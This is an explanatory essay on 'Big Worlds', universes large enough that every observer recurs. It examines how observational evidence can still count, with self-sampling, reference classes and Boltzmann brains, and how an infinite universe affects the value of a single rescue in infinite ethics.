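# Big Worlds: puzzles of evidence, value and choice when every observer recurs

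## What a Big World is and why we may live in one

A Big World is a universe, or a collection of universes, so large and varied that every observation a human being could make very probably occurs somewhere in it. In such a world, everyone alive here has a counterpart far away with the same name and memories, and another whose life matched theirs until this morning. Philosophers care about the idea because it complicates ordinary thinking about evidence, value and choice. If every observation occurs somewhere, it is unclear how an observation can count against a theory. It is also unclear what one more good deed adds to a world that already contains endless good, or what a person is choosing when countless copies of them face the same choice.

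The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, defines a Big World as one "big enough and random enough" to make it highly probable that somebody makes each possible human observation. An observation here is everything in the observer's mind, true or not, so a hallucinated telescope reading counts too. The restriction to human observations excludes alien or divine experiences of infinite complexity, which random physical processes might never produce. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *For The People Who Are Still Alive* (2008), defines a Big World more briefly as a universe that is large relative to the space of possibilities.

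The definitions don't always cover the same worlds. An endless crystal that repeats the same few atoms is enormous compared with the number of possible arrangements of any small patch of it, but it contains no observers, and Bostrom's "random enough" condition excludes it. Bostrom's definition also requires less than Yudkowsky's wording seems to, since a world could contain every human observation without containing every possible galaxy.

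An observer-moment is one observer's total experience at one time. A copy is another instance of the same observer-moment, or of the same mind, whether far away in space, in another quantum branch or in another universe.

### Why size brings repetition

The argument from size to copies is short.

1. A finite region of space has only finitely many distinguishable states.
2. Each of those states has some chance *p*, greater than zero, of arising in any given region.
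3. Regions far enough apart develop independently, so the chance that none of *N* regions is in the chosen state is (1 − *p*)^*N*.
4. The chance of at least one instance is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which tends to 1 as *N* grows.

However small *p* is, a large enough *N* makes at least one occurrence almost certain. The chance is about 63% when *N* equals 1/*p*, and it passes 99% with five times as many regions. The physicists Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, use the same formula for the chance that a given set of data occurs at least once.

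Step 1 would fail in classical physics, where a particle's position can take infinitely many values. The cosmologists Garriga and Vilenkin, in *Many worlds in one* (2001), argue that quantum mechanics limits how finely histories can differ. They divide the history of a region the size of our observable universe into cells of space and time, and the possible values of each physical quantity into bins. The cells and bins cannot shrink indefinitely, because histories that differ too finely interfere with one another and stop being distinct alternatives. A finite number of cells, with a finite number of bins each, gives a finite number of histories. Proposed limits on how much entropy a region can hold also suggest that the number is finite.

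Step 2 is easy to overlook, but without it, infinitely many regions and finitely many histories guarantee only that *some* history recurs endlessly. An endless list of digits can start with 7 and continue with only 3s, so that 7 appears just once. *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (2013) reconstructs the argument from an infinite homogeneous space and a finite stock of histories, and concludes that every history must repeat, which does not follow without a claim about probabilities. Garriga and Vilenkin do claim that every history allowed by the exact conservation laws has a non-zero probability, but they still call their case "far from being a rigorous proof". Even if all the steps hold, the conclusion has probability 1 but is not logically necessary. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* points out that an infinite universe could contain a given history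 only finitely many times, although the probability of that is zero.

Bostrom's argument needs less, because the definition of a Big World requires only observations. Black holes emit particles at random, and there is a minute chance that the particles will form any given object, including a human brain in any given state. A gas cloud could in principle do the same by thermal fluctuation. A brain formed by a random fluctuation, with false memories and perceptions, is usually called a Boltzmann brain. If there are infinitely many black holes, every possible human observation occurs somewhere with probability one.

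### How far away the copies are

The cosmologist Max Tegmark estimates in *Parallel Universes* (2003) that the nearest identical copy of a given person is about 10^(10^29) metres away. A sphere 100 light-years in radius identical to the one around us should lie about 10^(10^91) metres away, and a copy of our Hubble volume, the region out to the most distant objects we can see, about 10^(10^115) metres away.

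The largest figure comes from a deliberately crude count. Two protons cannot share a quantum state, so at temperatures below 10^8 kelvin a Hubble volume has room for about 10^115 of them (ours holds only about 10^80). If each place is either full or empty, there are 2^(10^115) possible arrangements, or roughly 10^(10^115). Finding a match should take about that many volumes, and the distance to it scales as the cube root of that number. Taking the cube root divides the exponent 10^115 by three, which lowers the 115 by only about 0.5. Yudkowsky gives the same figure in light-years that Tegmark gives in metres, but the slip is harmless because a light-year is about 10^16 metres, so the change adds only 16 to an exponent of 10^115.

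These numbers are unreliable as distances. Tegmark expects the nearest copy of a person to be much closer, because planet formation and evolution make people more likely than random heaps of protons. Garriga and Vilenkin count whole histories instead of momentary states and get an upper limit of about *e*^(10^244) histories. The exponent 244 drops below 150 if the cells are the size of atoms. The argument depends only on the counts being finite.

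### Routes to a Big World

Infinite space is the least exotic way to get a Big World, provided matter is spread through it evenly and randomly enough for observers to recur. The evidence for evenness is good as far as telescopes reach. Tegmark reports that the mass inside randomly placed spheres varies by about 100% at a radius of 3 × 10^23 metres, by 1% at 10^25 metres, and by about one part in 100,000 at the edge of the observable universe. Randomness is more of an inference, which Tegmark draws from inflation, a brief and very rapid stretching of early space in which quantum fluctuations set the starting conditions everywhere. If matter thins out to nothing beyond the horizon, or if the starting conditions there were not random, space could be infinite and contain no copies of any observer.

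In 1979 Ellis and Brundrit had to assume that space is infinite to argue for regions very like ours, whereas Garriga and Vilenkin derive infinite space from inflation. In most models, they write, inflation is eternal, meaning that it never stops everywhere at once. It ends in some regions while the rest keeps growing, and each region where it has ended is, on a natural choice of time coordinate, an infinite universe with infinitely many galaxies. In some versions the constants of nature also differ from one region to the next. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, stresses that this multiverse is a hypothesis without experimental confirmation, though built largely from well-tested physics.

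Physicists are less united on inflation than popular accounts suggest. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) polled 1,675 people through the American Physical Society's magazine, and only a narrow majority chose inflation, eternal or not, as the best explanation of the early universe's uniformity and flatness. The poll was online and open, so its respondents were not a random sample. There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. According to *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Swampland* (2025), eternal inflation is impossible if the de Sitter conjecture, a proposed restriction drawn from string theory, is true. But the same review warns that the restriction may be a "lamppost effect", an artefact of which cases theorists are able to study.

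Quantum mechanics could make ours a Big World whatever the size of space. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch. Yudkowsky regards this as the strongest single reason to believe in a Big World. In the poll by Afshordi and colleagues, 11% chose many-worlds and 35.7% chose the older Copenhagen interpretation. Experiments cannot settle which is right because, as Janssen notes, the interpretations make identical predictions.

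Another question is whether branches supply copies in the required sense. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that this depends on how much of the local physical state has to match. Yudkowsky replied that there should be vastly more branches than possible patterns of neurons firing, which is enough if only the brain has to match. He also has a deeper doubt, which applies however the copies arise. He is unsure whether a computer running one mind on three processors in perfect step contains three people or one.

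Tegmark's most speculative proposal is that every mathematical structure exists physically, so universes with different fundamental equations are as real as ours. It assumes that our world is a mathematical structure and that no such structure is more real than another. The arguments for it are philosophical. One is that it explains why these equations hold and not others. If the proposal is true, we live in a Big World, but it gives people who doubt the other arguments for a Big World little additional reason to believe in one.

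Yudkowsky, crediting Tegmark, lists three reasons to think we live in a Big World and calls them independent: infinite space, inflation and the quantum branching of many-worlds. The first two are linked, because inflation is one of the main grounds for thinking space is infinite, but many-worlds is independent of both.

### What recent measurements allow

Cosmologists describe the curvature of space with a number, Ω_K. It is zero for flat space, positive for open space and negative for closed space, which is finite and curves back on itself like the surface of a ball. Flat and open space are infinite if their topology, the way they connect up, is the simplest possible.

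Results from 2025 and 2026 put Ω_K close to zero but slightly favour an open universe. *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025) has Ω_K = 0.0019 ± 0.0015. Using data from DESI, a large galaxy survey, *SPT-3G D1* (2025) finds 0.0027 ± 0.0012, which is 2.5 standard deviations from flat, and *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) has 0.0021 ± 0.0011. This preference for an open universe depends on how the data are analysed and modelled. In *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026), it falls from 2.4 standard deviations to below 2 under a different analysis of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the sky. *The open-Universe signal* (2026) attributes a similar hint to an overly rigid model of the universe, since the hint vanishes when the model allows for new physics. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) uses a method that assumes much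 less about the universe's contents and still favours an open universe, whereas the Planck satellite's 2018 data on their own favoured a closed one. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) judges flatness broadly consistent with the evidence, which seems right.

No measurement of this kind can show that space is infinite, because a big enough sphere looks flat. If space is closed, the Atacama data put its radius of curvature above 343 billion light-years. A closed space of that radius has a volume of 2π²*R*³, enough for a few thousand Hubble volumes. That is far too small for us to expect copies, because the radius is only about 10^27.5 metres, while Tegmark's estimate of the distance to the nearest copy is about 10^(10^29) metres.

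Topology is a separate gap. A flat universe can be finite if a traveller who goes far enough in one direction arrives back at the start, as in a video game where the right edge of the screen joins the left. Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, call it a misconception that curvature alone settles whether space is infinite; flat space has 18 possible topologies. If the way round were short enough, the same circle of ancient light would appear in two parts of the sky. Searches have found no such pairs, so the shortest trip round the universe through our location is at least about 98.5% of the diameter of the sphere from which that light reaches us, and at least about 103% for some topologies. A finite universe only slightly bigger than the visible one therefore remains possible. (Copi and colleagues call the repeated images "clones", but they are images of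 one object whose light reached us by different routes, not copies in the sense used above.) On this evidence, the infinite-space multiverse is the simplest model that fits but is still an extrapolation, although Tegmark described it as uncontroversial in 2003 and again in *The Mathematical Universe* (2007).

### Very large and infinite

A Big World need not be infinite. A large enough finite universe could meet Bostrom's definition, which requires only that *N* be large enough to make every human observation highly probable. In an infinite universe, the chance of at least one instance is exactly 1, and the expected number of instances is infinite. Writers often conflate the two cases. A commenter on *Shock Level 5* (2010), a forum post by Roko about choice in Big Worlds, objected that many-worlds gives very many copies, but not infinitely many without further assumptions. Others replied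 that a quantum state spreads over infinitely many configurations, so counting copies may be the wrong idea.

The difference matters most for fractions. A measure assigns weights to worlds, places or observer-moments so that the weights add up to one. Finitely many copies can each have an equal share, but the copies on an infinite list cannot, because equal weights would add up to infinity if they were above zero and to zero otherwise. Counting does not settle the fractions either. The multiples of eight can be paired off with the even numbers, so there are exactly as many of each, yet in any long stretch of the number line the even numbers are about four times as common. Saying that most observers see a certain thing therefore requires choosing a measure, and Janssen writes that this problem is unsolved for eternal inflation.

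Measures matter because reasoning about evidence and about action both depend on weights. Bayes's theorem is the rule for revising a belief in a theory *T* on evidence *E*:

P(*T*|*E*) = P(*E*|*T*) × P(*T*) / P(*E*)

Evidence raises a theory's probability only if the evidence is more probable given the theory than it is overall. In a Big World, much depends on how we word the evidence, because "someone observes this" is probable on almost any theory, while "we observe this" may not be. Evidence like "we observe this", which is about who, where or when one is, is called indexical evidence.

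The standard rule for choosing between actions is to maximise expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If each life counts equally, a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives has the same expected utility as saving five for certain. In a world where every outcome happens somewhere, these probabilities need a new interpretation. Some writers replace them with a measure of how real each outcome is, or of how much the agent cares about it.

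## Two theories of the cosmic background temperature: how can evidence count?

Faint microwave radiation reaches Earth from every direction at a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin (K), or 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Bostrom asks how measuring this temperature could decide between two theories, T1, which puts it at 2.7 K, and T2, which puts it at 3.1 K. Both theories imply that we live in a Big World. An astronomer would treat a reading of 2.7 K as strong evidence against T2. But even if T2 is true, some observers read 2.7 K, because their instruments fail or a random fluctuation has given them a false memory of the reading.

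### Why the reading seems to favour neither theory

Let E be the statement "someone observes 2.7 K", and let B be the assumption that the world is Big. Bayes's theorem then gives

P(T1|E&B) = P(E|T1&B) × P(T1|B) / P(E|B)

In a Big World, someone almost certainly observes 2.7 K whichever theory is true. P(E|T1&B) and P(E|B) are therefore both about 1, so they cancel and T1 keeps its prior probability. If the two theories started at 50% each, they stay at 50%, as they would have after a reading of 3.1 K.

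Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine showed that a scientist can always save a theory from a bad result by changing some other assumption, though evidence can still make the theory improbable. Bostrom's argument is more radical, because every Big World theory gives every possible observation the same probability.

The problem also extends beyond cosmology, because the calculation doesn't depend on what T1 and T2 are about. They could equally be theories about the boiling point of water. If the argument were right, astronomers could learn only that the world is Big, and after that, building more telescopes would be pointless. Even that conclusion would undermine its own support, since it makes the observations behind it worthless. Bostrom concludes that the argument must misdescribe the evidence, because cosmologists plainly do learn from their data.

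Excluding hallucinating observers and counting only accurate observations doesn't help, because the fluctuations that produce brains can also produce instruments and surroundings. On T2, there are small regions where the radiation happens to be at 2.7 K, with a working receiver and a competent observer inside, so it is nearly certain on both theories that someone accurately observes 2.7 K. The restriction might let evidence support claims about the very largest structures, such as superclusters of galaxies, which random processes may be unable to produce, but most of science concerns smaller things.

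Blanket trust in one's own observations would also need limits. A patient in a detox unit who feels bugs crawling under the skin, and knows that nearly everyone in that position is hallucinating, should not believe in the bugs. Anyone proposing a rule has to explain why deluded observers give reason to doubt one's own observations in the detox unit but not in a Big World.

### Evidence about us

Bostrom's repair first strengthens the statement of the evidence to E′, "we observe 2.7 K". This indexical evidence can favour one theory where E cannot. *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (Dorr and Arntzenius 2016) gives an everyday case. A guest and 20 friends book all 21 rooms of a hotel, which has either 20 red rooms or only one. They choose rooms at random, and the guest's room is red. "Someone is in a red room" was certain either way. "I am in a red room" has probability 20/21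 in the first kind of hotel and 1/21 in the second, so it favours the first by 20 to 1.

In the hotel, the random choice of rooms supplies the probabilities. Nobody assigned observers their places in the universe at random, so Bostrom adds the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), which says that each of us should reason as if we had been picked at random from a group of observers called the reference class. For this problem, the class consists of all past, present and future observers. The probability that we measure 2.7 K, given a theory, is then the fraction of these observers who would measure 2.7 K if the theory were true.

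Bostrom intends SSA as a rule for rational belief, not as a claim that a cosmic lottery assigns souls to bodies. He compares it to David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which someone who knows that an outcome has a 30% chance should be 30% confident of it.

Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose that one observer in a hundred measures 2.7 K on T1, and one in a billion does on T2, through delusion or an unusual location. If the theories start out equally probable,

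P(T1|E′) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.000000001 × 0.5) ≈ 0.9999999

The reading now favours T1 by ten million to one, although both theories make it certain that someone gets it.

Bostrom's own illustration is smaller. God tosses a fair coin and creates three people in separate rooms. If the coin lands heads, two have black beards and one has a white beard; if tails, two have white beards and one has a black beard. Everyone knows this, and one of them looks in a mirror and sees a black beard. By SSA, the probability of seeing black is 2/3 given heads and 1/3 given tails, so

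P(heads|black) = (2/3 × 1/2) / (2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

The bare fact that a black-bearded person exists would have left heads at 1/2, because there is at least one either way.

### Choosing the reference class

Bostrom leaves open how to choose a reference class in general, and Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, reports no consensus. A class can be too narrow to be useful. Srednicki and Hartle imagine a universe that goes through a vast number of cycles, each entirely red or entirely blue. On one theory all the cycles are red, and on the other only some are. We see red. If the class contains all observers, and 1% of cycles are red on the second theory, our observation favours the first by a hundred to one. If the class contains only observers who see what we see, everyone in it sees red on both theories, so our observation again favours neither.

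A wide class has the opposite fault of seeming to settle factual questions without investigation. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, objects that SSA leads to the Doomsday Argument. Each of us is roughly the 60 billionth human. If 200 billion humans ever live, the chance that a random human has that birth rank is 1 in 200 billion. If 200 trillion do, it is 1 in 200 trillion. SSA with all humans as the class therefore favours the smaller total by a thousand to one. Neal finds this absurd, mainly because the result depends on the choice of class, which doesn't reflect any belief about the world. Dorr and Arntzenius similarly worry that it seems foolish to reject a serious theory that implies countless strangely shaped aliens just because one sees two arms and two legs in the mirror.

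Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) propose a narrow class that still lets evidence count. In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, they include only observers whose beliefs about themselves and their surroundings are exactly the same at a given instant. The class can then be fixed before the experiment. Just before an astronomer switches on the receiver, countless others are in the same state of mind. On T1 nearly all of them go on to read 2.7 K, and on T2 almost none do, so the reading favours T1. The proposal also gives more weight to possible universes with more such observers, much as the Self-Indication Assumption does.

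On this approach, different people can rightly reach different answers. In an example that Azhar and colleagues credit to Garriga and Vilenkin, half of all civilisations are large, half are small, and each has one astronomer. An astronomer should think they are equally likely to be in a large civilisation or a small one. An ordinary citizen should expect to be in a large one, because most citizens are.

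Azhar and colleagues defend the assumption that we are typical of our class by arguing that it maximises the expected fraction of observers who predict correctly. Azhar's earlier paper, *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016), warns against assuming that we are typical, partly because our situation in a multiverse is so hard to characterise.

### Doing without the random sample

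Neal proposes instead that one condition on everything one remembers, including trivial details such as one's opinion of rice pudding, but only in the form "someone with exactly these memories exists". This requires neither a sample nor a reference class. In a universe of moderate size, such a detailed description fits at most one person, so the indexical evidence is unnecessary.

The method fails once copies are likely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a given observer's chance of having all of one's memories, including the 2.7 K reading, is 10^−100 on T1 and 10^−107 on T2. Among 10^50 observers, the chance that anyone has them is about 10^−50 on T1 and 10^−57 on T2, so the reading favours T1 by ten million to one, as before. Among 10^200 observers, someone almost certainly has them on either theory, so the reading favours neither.

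Neal knows this and, when discussing deluded observers, considers only universes too small for exact duplicates to be likely. Dorr and Arntzenius call it "patently unreasonable" to ignore larger ones. Tomasik points out another difficulty in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*. The bigger the universe, the more likely it is to contain someone with one's memories, so Neal's method favours the universes in which it stops working.

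Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, accept the conclusion that Bostrom calls absurd. They treat the whole human record as the evidence, and argue that it cannot distinguish between theories if each makes it certain that this record occurs somewhere. They say we have no evidence that any process selected us at random, and they use the term "selection fallacy" for the mistake of calculating as if one had.

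Their example is a theory on which intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and greatly outnumber humans. If they outnumber us by a thousand to one, SSA applied to all intelligent beings counts against that theory by about a thousand to one, before anyone looks at Jupiter. And if noticing that one is human were like a random draw, the fact that both authors are human would raise those odds to about a million to one, which is clearly wrong. This is a good argument against a wide reference class, but a weaker one against sampling itself. Under the narrow definition used by Azhar and colleagues, people who know they are human are not in the same reference class as Jovians.

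Two replies from 2007 criticize how Hartle and Srednicki calculate probabilities. *Typicality Defended* argues that the probabilities a theory gives to all the possible observations should add up to one. But "someone sees red" and "someone sees blue" can both be certain, and their probabilities then add up to two.

The other reply, in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (Bousso, Freivogel and Yang, 2007), is that on Hartle and Srednicki's view, building a second laboratory would make the results of the first less conclusive. If a theory gives some result a probability of one in a thousand, getting that result in the only laboratory counts strongly against the theory. With ten thousand laboratories, at least one would almost certainly get it even if the theory were true. Hartle and Srednicki could answer that two laboratories on Earth are easy to tell apart, and that their data include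 the differences. That answer is not available for the exact copies that a Big World contains.

### Infinitely many observers

Bostrom's paper assumes that the number of observers is finite, though enormous. With infinitely many, the fraction that SSA requires depends on the order in which we count them. Let R stand for a regular observer and F for a freak one produced by a random fluctuation, and suppose there are infinitely many of each. If we list them as RRRFRRRF..., three quarters of any long stretch are regular. If we list the same observers as RFFFRFFF..., one quarter are. Both lists include everyone, because neither kind runs out. In the same way, we can make the fraction who read 2.7 K large or small on either theory.

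Counting outwards through space is a natural way to choose an order. *Anthropics in infinite universes*, a forum post, suggests taking the fraction inside a growing sphere. If the fraction settles to the same value wherever the sphere is centred, that value is the probability. This works for an infinite space filled evenly with matter, but the post notes that "radius" is not clearly defined in relativistic spacetime.

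Eternal inflation is a harder case because it keeps producing new regions at a growing rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the number of new regions doubles at every step. Half of the new regions are of kind A, where observers appear after one step, and half are of kind B, where equally many appear after eleven. If we count the observers who have appeared by any late time, those in A regions outnumber those in B regions by about a thousand to one, because most B regions are still too young to have any. If we instead pair each A region with a B region of the same age and count all the observers each ever produces, the numbers are equal.

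This is the measure problem in cosmology. As *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) explains, different ways of slicing spacetime into moments can give different answers, and cosmologists have not agreed on a natural way to slice it. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025), however, says that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. Cosmologists also disagree on a related question, which measure to put on possible histories of the universe. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) cites one measure that makes the probability of inflation almost 1 and another that makes it 1 in 10^85.

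Even an agreed measure would only define the fractions. Srednicki and Hartle point out that we would still have to decide whether to treat ourselves as typical.

Dorr and Arntzenius handle both questions through a person's priors, the probabilities that person would assign before any evidence. These priors cover statements like "I observe 2.7 K" as well as statements about what the world contains, so they can give the reading a probability on each theory even when there is no unique fraction of observers who get that reading. Dorr and Arntzenius also drop the usual requirement that probabilities add up over infinite collections, so each place in an infinite world can have probability zero while the whole has probability one.

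That makes equal treatment of places possible, but it doesn't determine how probable the reading is. Determining that requires a reason to prefer some priors to others, and Dorr and Arntzenius allow simplicity as such a reason. They say the framework makes sense of how cosmologists already reason about infinite worlds. It is clearer because it treats the choice of measure like other choices of prior, though people with different priors can still disagree.

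### When most observers are Boltzmann brains

Bostrom's repair also assumes that regular observers vastly outnumber freak ones. On some cosmologies the reverse is true. Srednicki and Hartle describe a simple model in which space is finite and, after a Big Bang, the universe settles into endless expansion. Boltzmann brains form very rarely, but they keep forming forever, so there are infinitely many. Only a tiny fraction have exactly our data, but that is still an infinite number.

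Under SSA, a reading of 2.7 K then no longer favours one theory over the other. Suppose that only one observer in 10^20 is ordinary, and that one Boltzmann brain in a million has the false impression of having read 2.7 K, whichever theory is true (these figures too are invented). The fraction of all observers with that impression is then about one in a million on both T1 and T2. The belief that we are probably Boltzmann brains also undermines itself, since it rests on physics that a Boltzmann brain has no reason to trust. *Realism about the external world* (2026) uses Carroll's name for this, "cognitive instability".

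Azhar and colleagues would reject any theory on which Boltzmann brains predominate, but Srednicki and Hartle would keep such a theory and assume that we are not typical. They test the theory together with a "xerographic distribution", the weights we give to being each of our copies. If we give weight only to copies close enough to a Big Bang, we should expect an orderly future, whereas a typical Boltzmann brain's next experiences would be chaotic. Each prediction that comes true supports the combination of theory and distribution. The test's weakness is that our record of past successes consists of memories, which some Boltzmann brains also have.

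Another reply, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), treats the problem as one about learning in general. It argues that without some bias towards regular patterns, we would have to conclude that we are probably Boltzmann brains, even in a universe that contained none. With a suitable bias, observers who know that Boltzmann brains are everywhere will still regard themselves as ordinary and make ordinary predictions. On this view, the number of Boltzmann brains is no reason to reject a cosmology.

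Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, agree that bias helps against scepticism, but find that it conflicts in puzzling ways with other principles, such as deferring to known chances.

### Whether reason fixes the weights

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, denies that rationality requires any particular division of probability among copies of an observer in the same world. Everyday uncertainty about one's place or time usually concerns a physical process. Someone who wakes without a clock, for example, is unsure how long they slept, and can estimate the probabilities from the biology of sleep. No process places a person in one copy rather than another, so there is no comparable basis for assigning probabilities among copies.

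In *Questioning Self-Location*, a 2026 summary of the argument, Adlam imagines seven duplicates of a sleeper, who each wake with a different hair colour. Before looking in a mirror, each bets on their own colour. Someone who wants the duplicates to win as much as possible in total should bet as if each colour had a probability of 1/7. But if the red-haired duplicate will die too soon to enjoy the money, the same person might prefer to bet as if red had a probability of zero. Adlam concludes that these probabilities reflect only how much the bettor cares about each duplicate. The same objection applies to Azhar and colleagues' defence of typicality, since someone might not share the goal of maximising the fraction of observers who are right.

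If Adlam is right, we are not rationally required to accept SSA, and the 2.7 K reading must count as evidence in some other way. Adlam answers that most scientific predictions are conditional, giving the probability that a system now in one state will be in another a moment later. A theory's laws give that probability however many copies of the system exist, so the result can confirm or disconfirm the theory as it would in a small universe. Adlam also suggests that scientists may simply assume they are not Boltzmann brains, since a Boltzmann brain has no prospect of doing science successfully.

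This answer is hard to apply to the background temperature. Adlam allows that constants and global features of a universe may be exceptions, and Srednicki and Hartle mention the background temperature as something that red and blue could stand for. One could restate the measurement as the conditional prediction that a receiver exposed to radiation at 3.1 K will very probably not read 2.7 K. But in a Big World some such receivers do read 2.7 K, so our reading counts against T2 only if we may assume that ours is not one of them. Srednicki and Hartle hold that every analysis of a laboratory experiment makes such an assumption.

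## One life saved in an infinite universe: does it matter?

A passer-by pulls a drowning child out of a pond. In a finite universe, the rescue adds one life to the total, and it is worth just as much however large that total is. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, considers a world with infinitely many good things and infinitely many bad ones. In the standard arithmetic of infinite quantities, adding a finite amount to an infinite one leaves it unchanged, so the rescue doesn't increase the amount of good in that world. A murder wouldn't change the totals either. Any theory that ranks acts by the total value of the world then implies that it makes no moral difference what anyone does. Bostrom calls this problem infinitarian paralysis.

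The threat applies to any theory that adds up value across the world, not just to utilitarianism about pleasure and pain. It also undermines everyday views on which doing good is one duty among several. It arises even if we aren't certain that the universe is infinite, because any chance that it is makes the expected total infinite or undefined for every act. A finite Big World causes no paralysis, however large it is. Bostrom also doubts that quantum branches cause paralysis, because their weights add up to one.

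A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post suggested that if nothing we do matters in an infinite world, we should act as if the world were finite, since only then is there anything to gain or lose. Bostrom works out a rule of this kind, which first compares acts by their chances of bringing about infinite good or infinite bad and uses finite values only to break ties. Alarmingly, the rule would justify wiping out a million human species for a 0.00000000000001% better chance of an infinite good. It would also make the wrongness of genocide depend on a slim chance that the universe is finite or that genocide somehow affects the chances of infinite good or bad.

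### Three ways to count the rescue

Other remedies change how we add up value. Imagine an endless row of regions, numbered outwards from the pond. Each contains one unit of value, except that ours contains none if the child drowns:

- with the rescue: 1, 1, 1, 1, …
- without it: 0, 1, 1, 1, …

(Including bad lives would make the totals undefined instead of infinite, but it wouldn't affect the comparisons below.)

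We could compare worlds by their average value per region. Over the first *n* regions, the average is 1 with the rescue and 1 − 1/*n* without it. The gap shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so the rescue makes no difference to the average in the limit. Averages do distinguish a world of all 2s from a world of all 1s. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) compares averaging to putting a dark filter on a camera lens, which makes a dazzling scene visible but hides the detail in the shadows.

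Comparing totals over growing regions works better. Over the first *n* regions, the total is *n* with the rescue and *n* − 1 without it, so the world with the rescue is always one life ahead. Bostrom discusses a rule of this kind from the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. Roughly, one world is better than another if we can enlarge any bounded region until the first world has the higher total, and it still has the higher total however much further we enlarge the region. By this rule, the world with the rescue is better whatever shape the regions have, because its total is one higher in every region that includes the pond.

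The shape of the expanding region we use to compare two worlds matters when they differ in infinitely many places. Carlsmith (2022), in *On infinite ethics*, adapts an example in which an endless line of immortal people all start out happy. On day 1 the first person becomes sad for ever, on day 2 the second person does, and so on. Among the first 100 people over the first 10 days, only 55 of the 1,000 person-days are sad, but among the first 10 people over the first 100 days, 955 are. In the mirror image of this world, everyone starts out sad and becomes happy for ever, one by one. The original world looks better if the region takes in people much faster than days, and the mirror image looks better if it takes in days much faster than people. Carlsmith prefers the mirror image, because everyone in it is sad for a finite time and happy for ever after.

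A ranking also doesn't tell us how much better one world is than another, which we need to know when outcomes are uncertain. Ord's method supplies the missing amounts by using the hyperreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers that includes infinitely large and infinitely small ones. An endless list of ordinary numbers can represent a hyperreal, and Ord represents the value of a world by the list of its running totals:

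- with the rescue: (1, 2, 3, 4, …) = ω
- without it: (0, 1, 2, 3, …) = ω − 1

Here ω is an infinite number, but unlike the infinity of standard arithmetic, it grows when we add one. The rescue is therefore worth exactly one life. Probabilities also work as they do in a finite world, so saving three people with probability *q* is better than saving two for certain if 3*q* is more than 2.

Bostrom had already explored this method in 2011, following a suggestion from Ord, and shown why the running totals are necessary. Lists that differ in only finitely many places count as equal, so if we used the values themselves, (0, 1, 1, 1, …) and (1, 1, 1, 1, …) would represent the same number and the rescue would again make no difference.

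The method sometimes depends on an arbitrary choice. Bostrom compares a world of all 0s with one whose values run 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1 and so on. The running totals of the second world repeat 1, −1, 0 for ever, so it is ahead, behind and level a third of the time each. To decide which world is better, we would have to choose an "ultrafilter", a rule for which infinite sets of places in the list are decisive. Some ultrafilters rank these worlds differently from others, and nobody can fully specify one. Bostrom dislikes having such an arbitrary choice at the foundations of ethics, whereas Ord is content to call these comparisons indeterminate. The rescue avoids this problem because saving one more life adds exactly one on every ultrafilter.

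A more serious problem is that the order of the list matters, as it did for fractions of infinitely many observers. If we move the values 1, 2, 3, … one place along and put a 0 in front, the total falls by ω. Space does not appear to have a natural starting point, though time may. Suppose the values along a line are …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, … and we add them outwards in both directions. Starting from −1 gives −2ω + 1, and starting from 1 gives 2ω − 1, so the same world is infinitely bad or infinitely good depending on where we start. Ord concedes that the method needs substantial further work before it can apply to a physically realistic universe.

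Schmied, in *A personal update on infinite ethics*, is willing to accept this. If we want infinity plus one to exceed infinity, we cannot also treat two infinite collections as equal whenever their members pair off, and an infinite rearrangement is such a pairing. A commenter on the post replies with the lists 1, −1, 2, −2, … and −1, 1, −2, 2, …. Depending on the ultrafilter, these lists either tie or differ by an infinite amount, and putting a 0 in front of both swaps the two outcomes. This is a good reason to distrust the method for comparing whole worlds that differ everywhere, but a weaker objection to using it for one rescue, which comes out one life better from any starting point.

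### Helping people and rearranging them

The dependence on order isn't a flaw peculiar to Ord's method. It results from a conflict between two principles that both seem obvious:

1. If a change makes someone better off and nobody worse off, it is an improvement. (This is the Pareto principle.)
2. If a change only rearranges which people have which levels of well-being, it makes the world neither better nor worse.

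Suppose that infinitely many children drown and infinitely many survive. Assign 0 to each child who drowns and 1 to each who survives. Saving one more child changes a single 0 to a 1, which is an improvement by the Pareto principle. But there are still infinitely many of each, so we could have got the same result by rearranging the old values among the children. By the second principle, under which such a rearrangement makes the outcome no better or worse, the rescue is worth nothing.

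Carlsmith gives a more dramatic case, in which an infinite population has one person for every whole number, including the negative ones, and each person's well-being equals their number. If everyone's well-being rises by one, everyone is better off, yet the world contains exactly the same levels of well-being as before. Taking a million units from everyone would also leave the levels the same.

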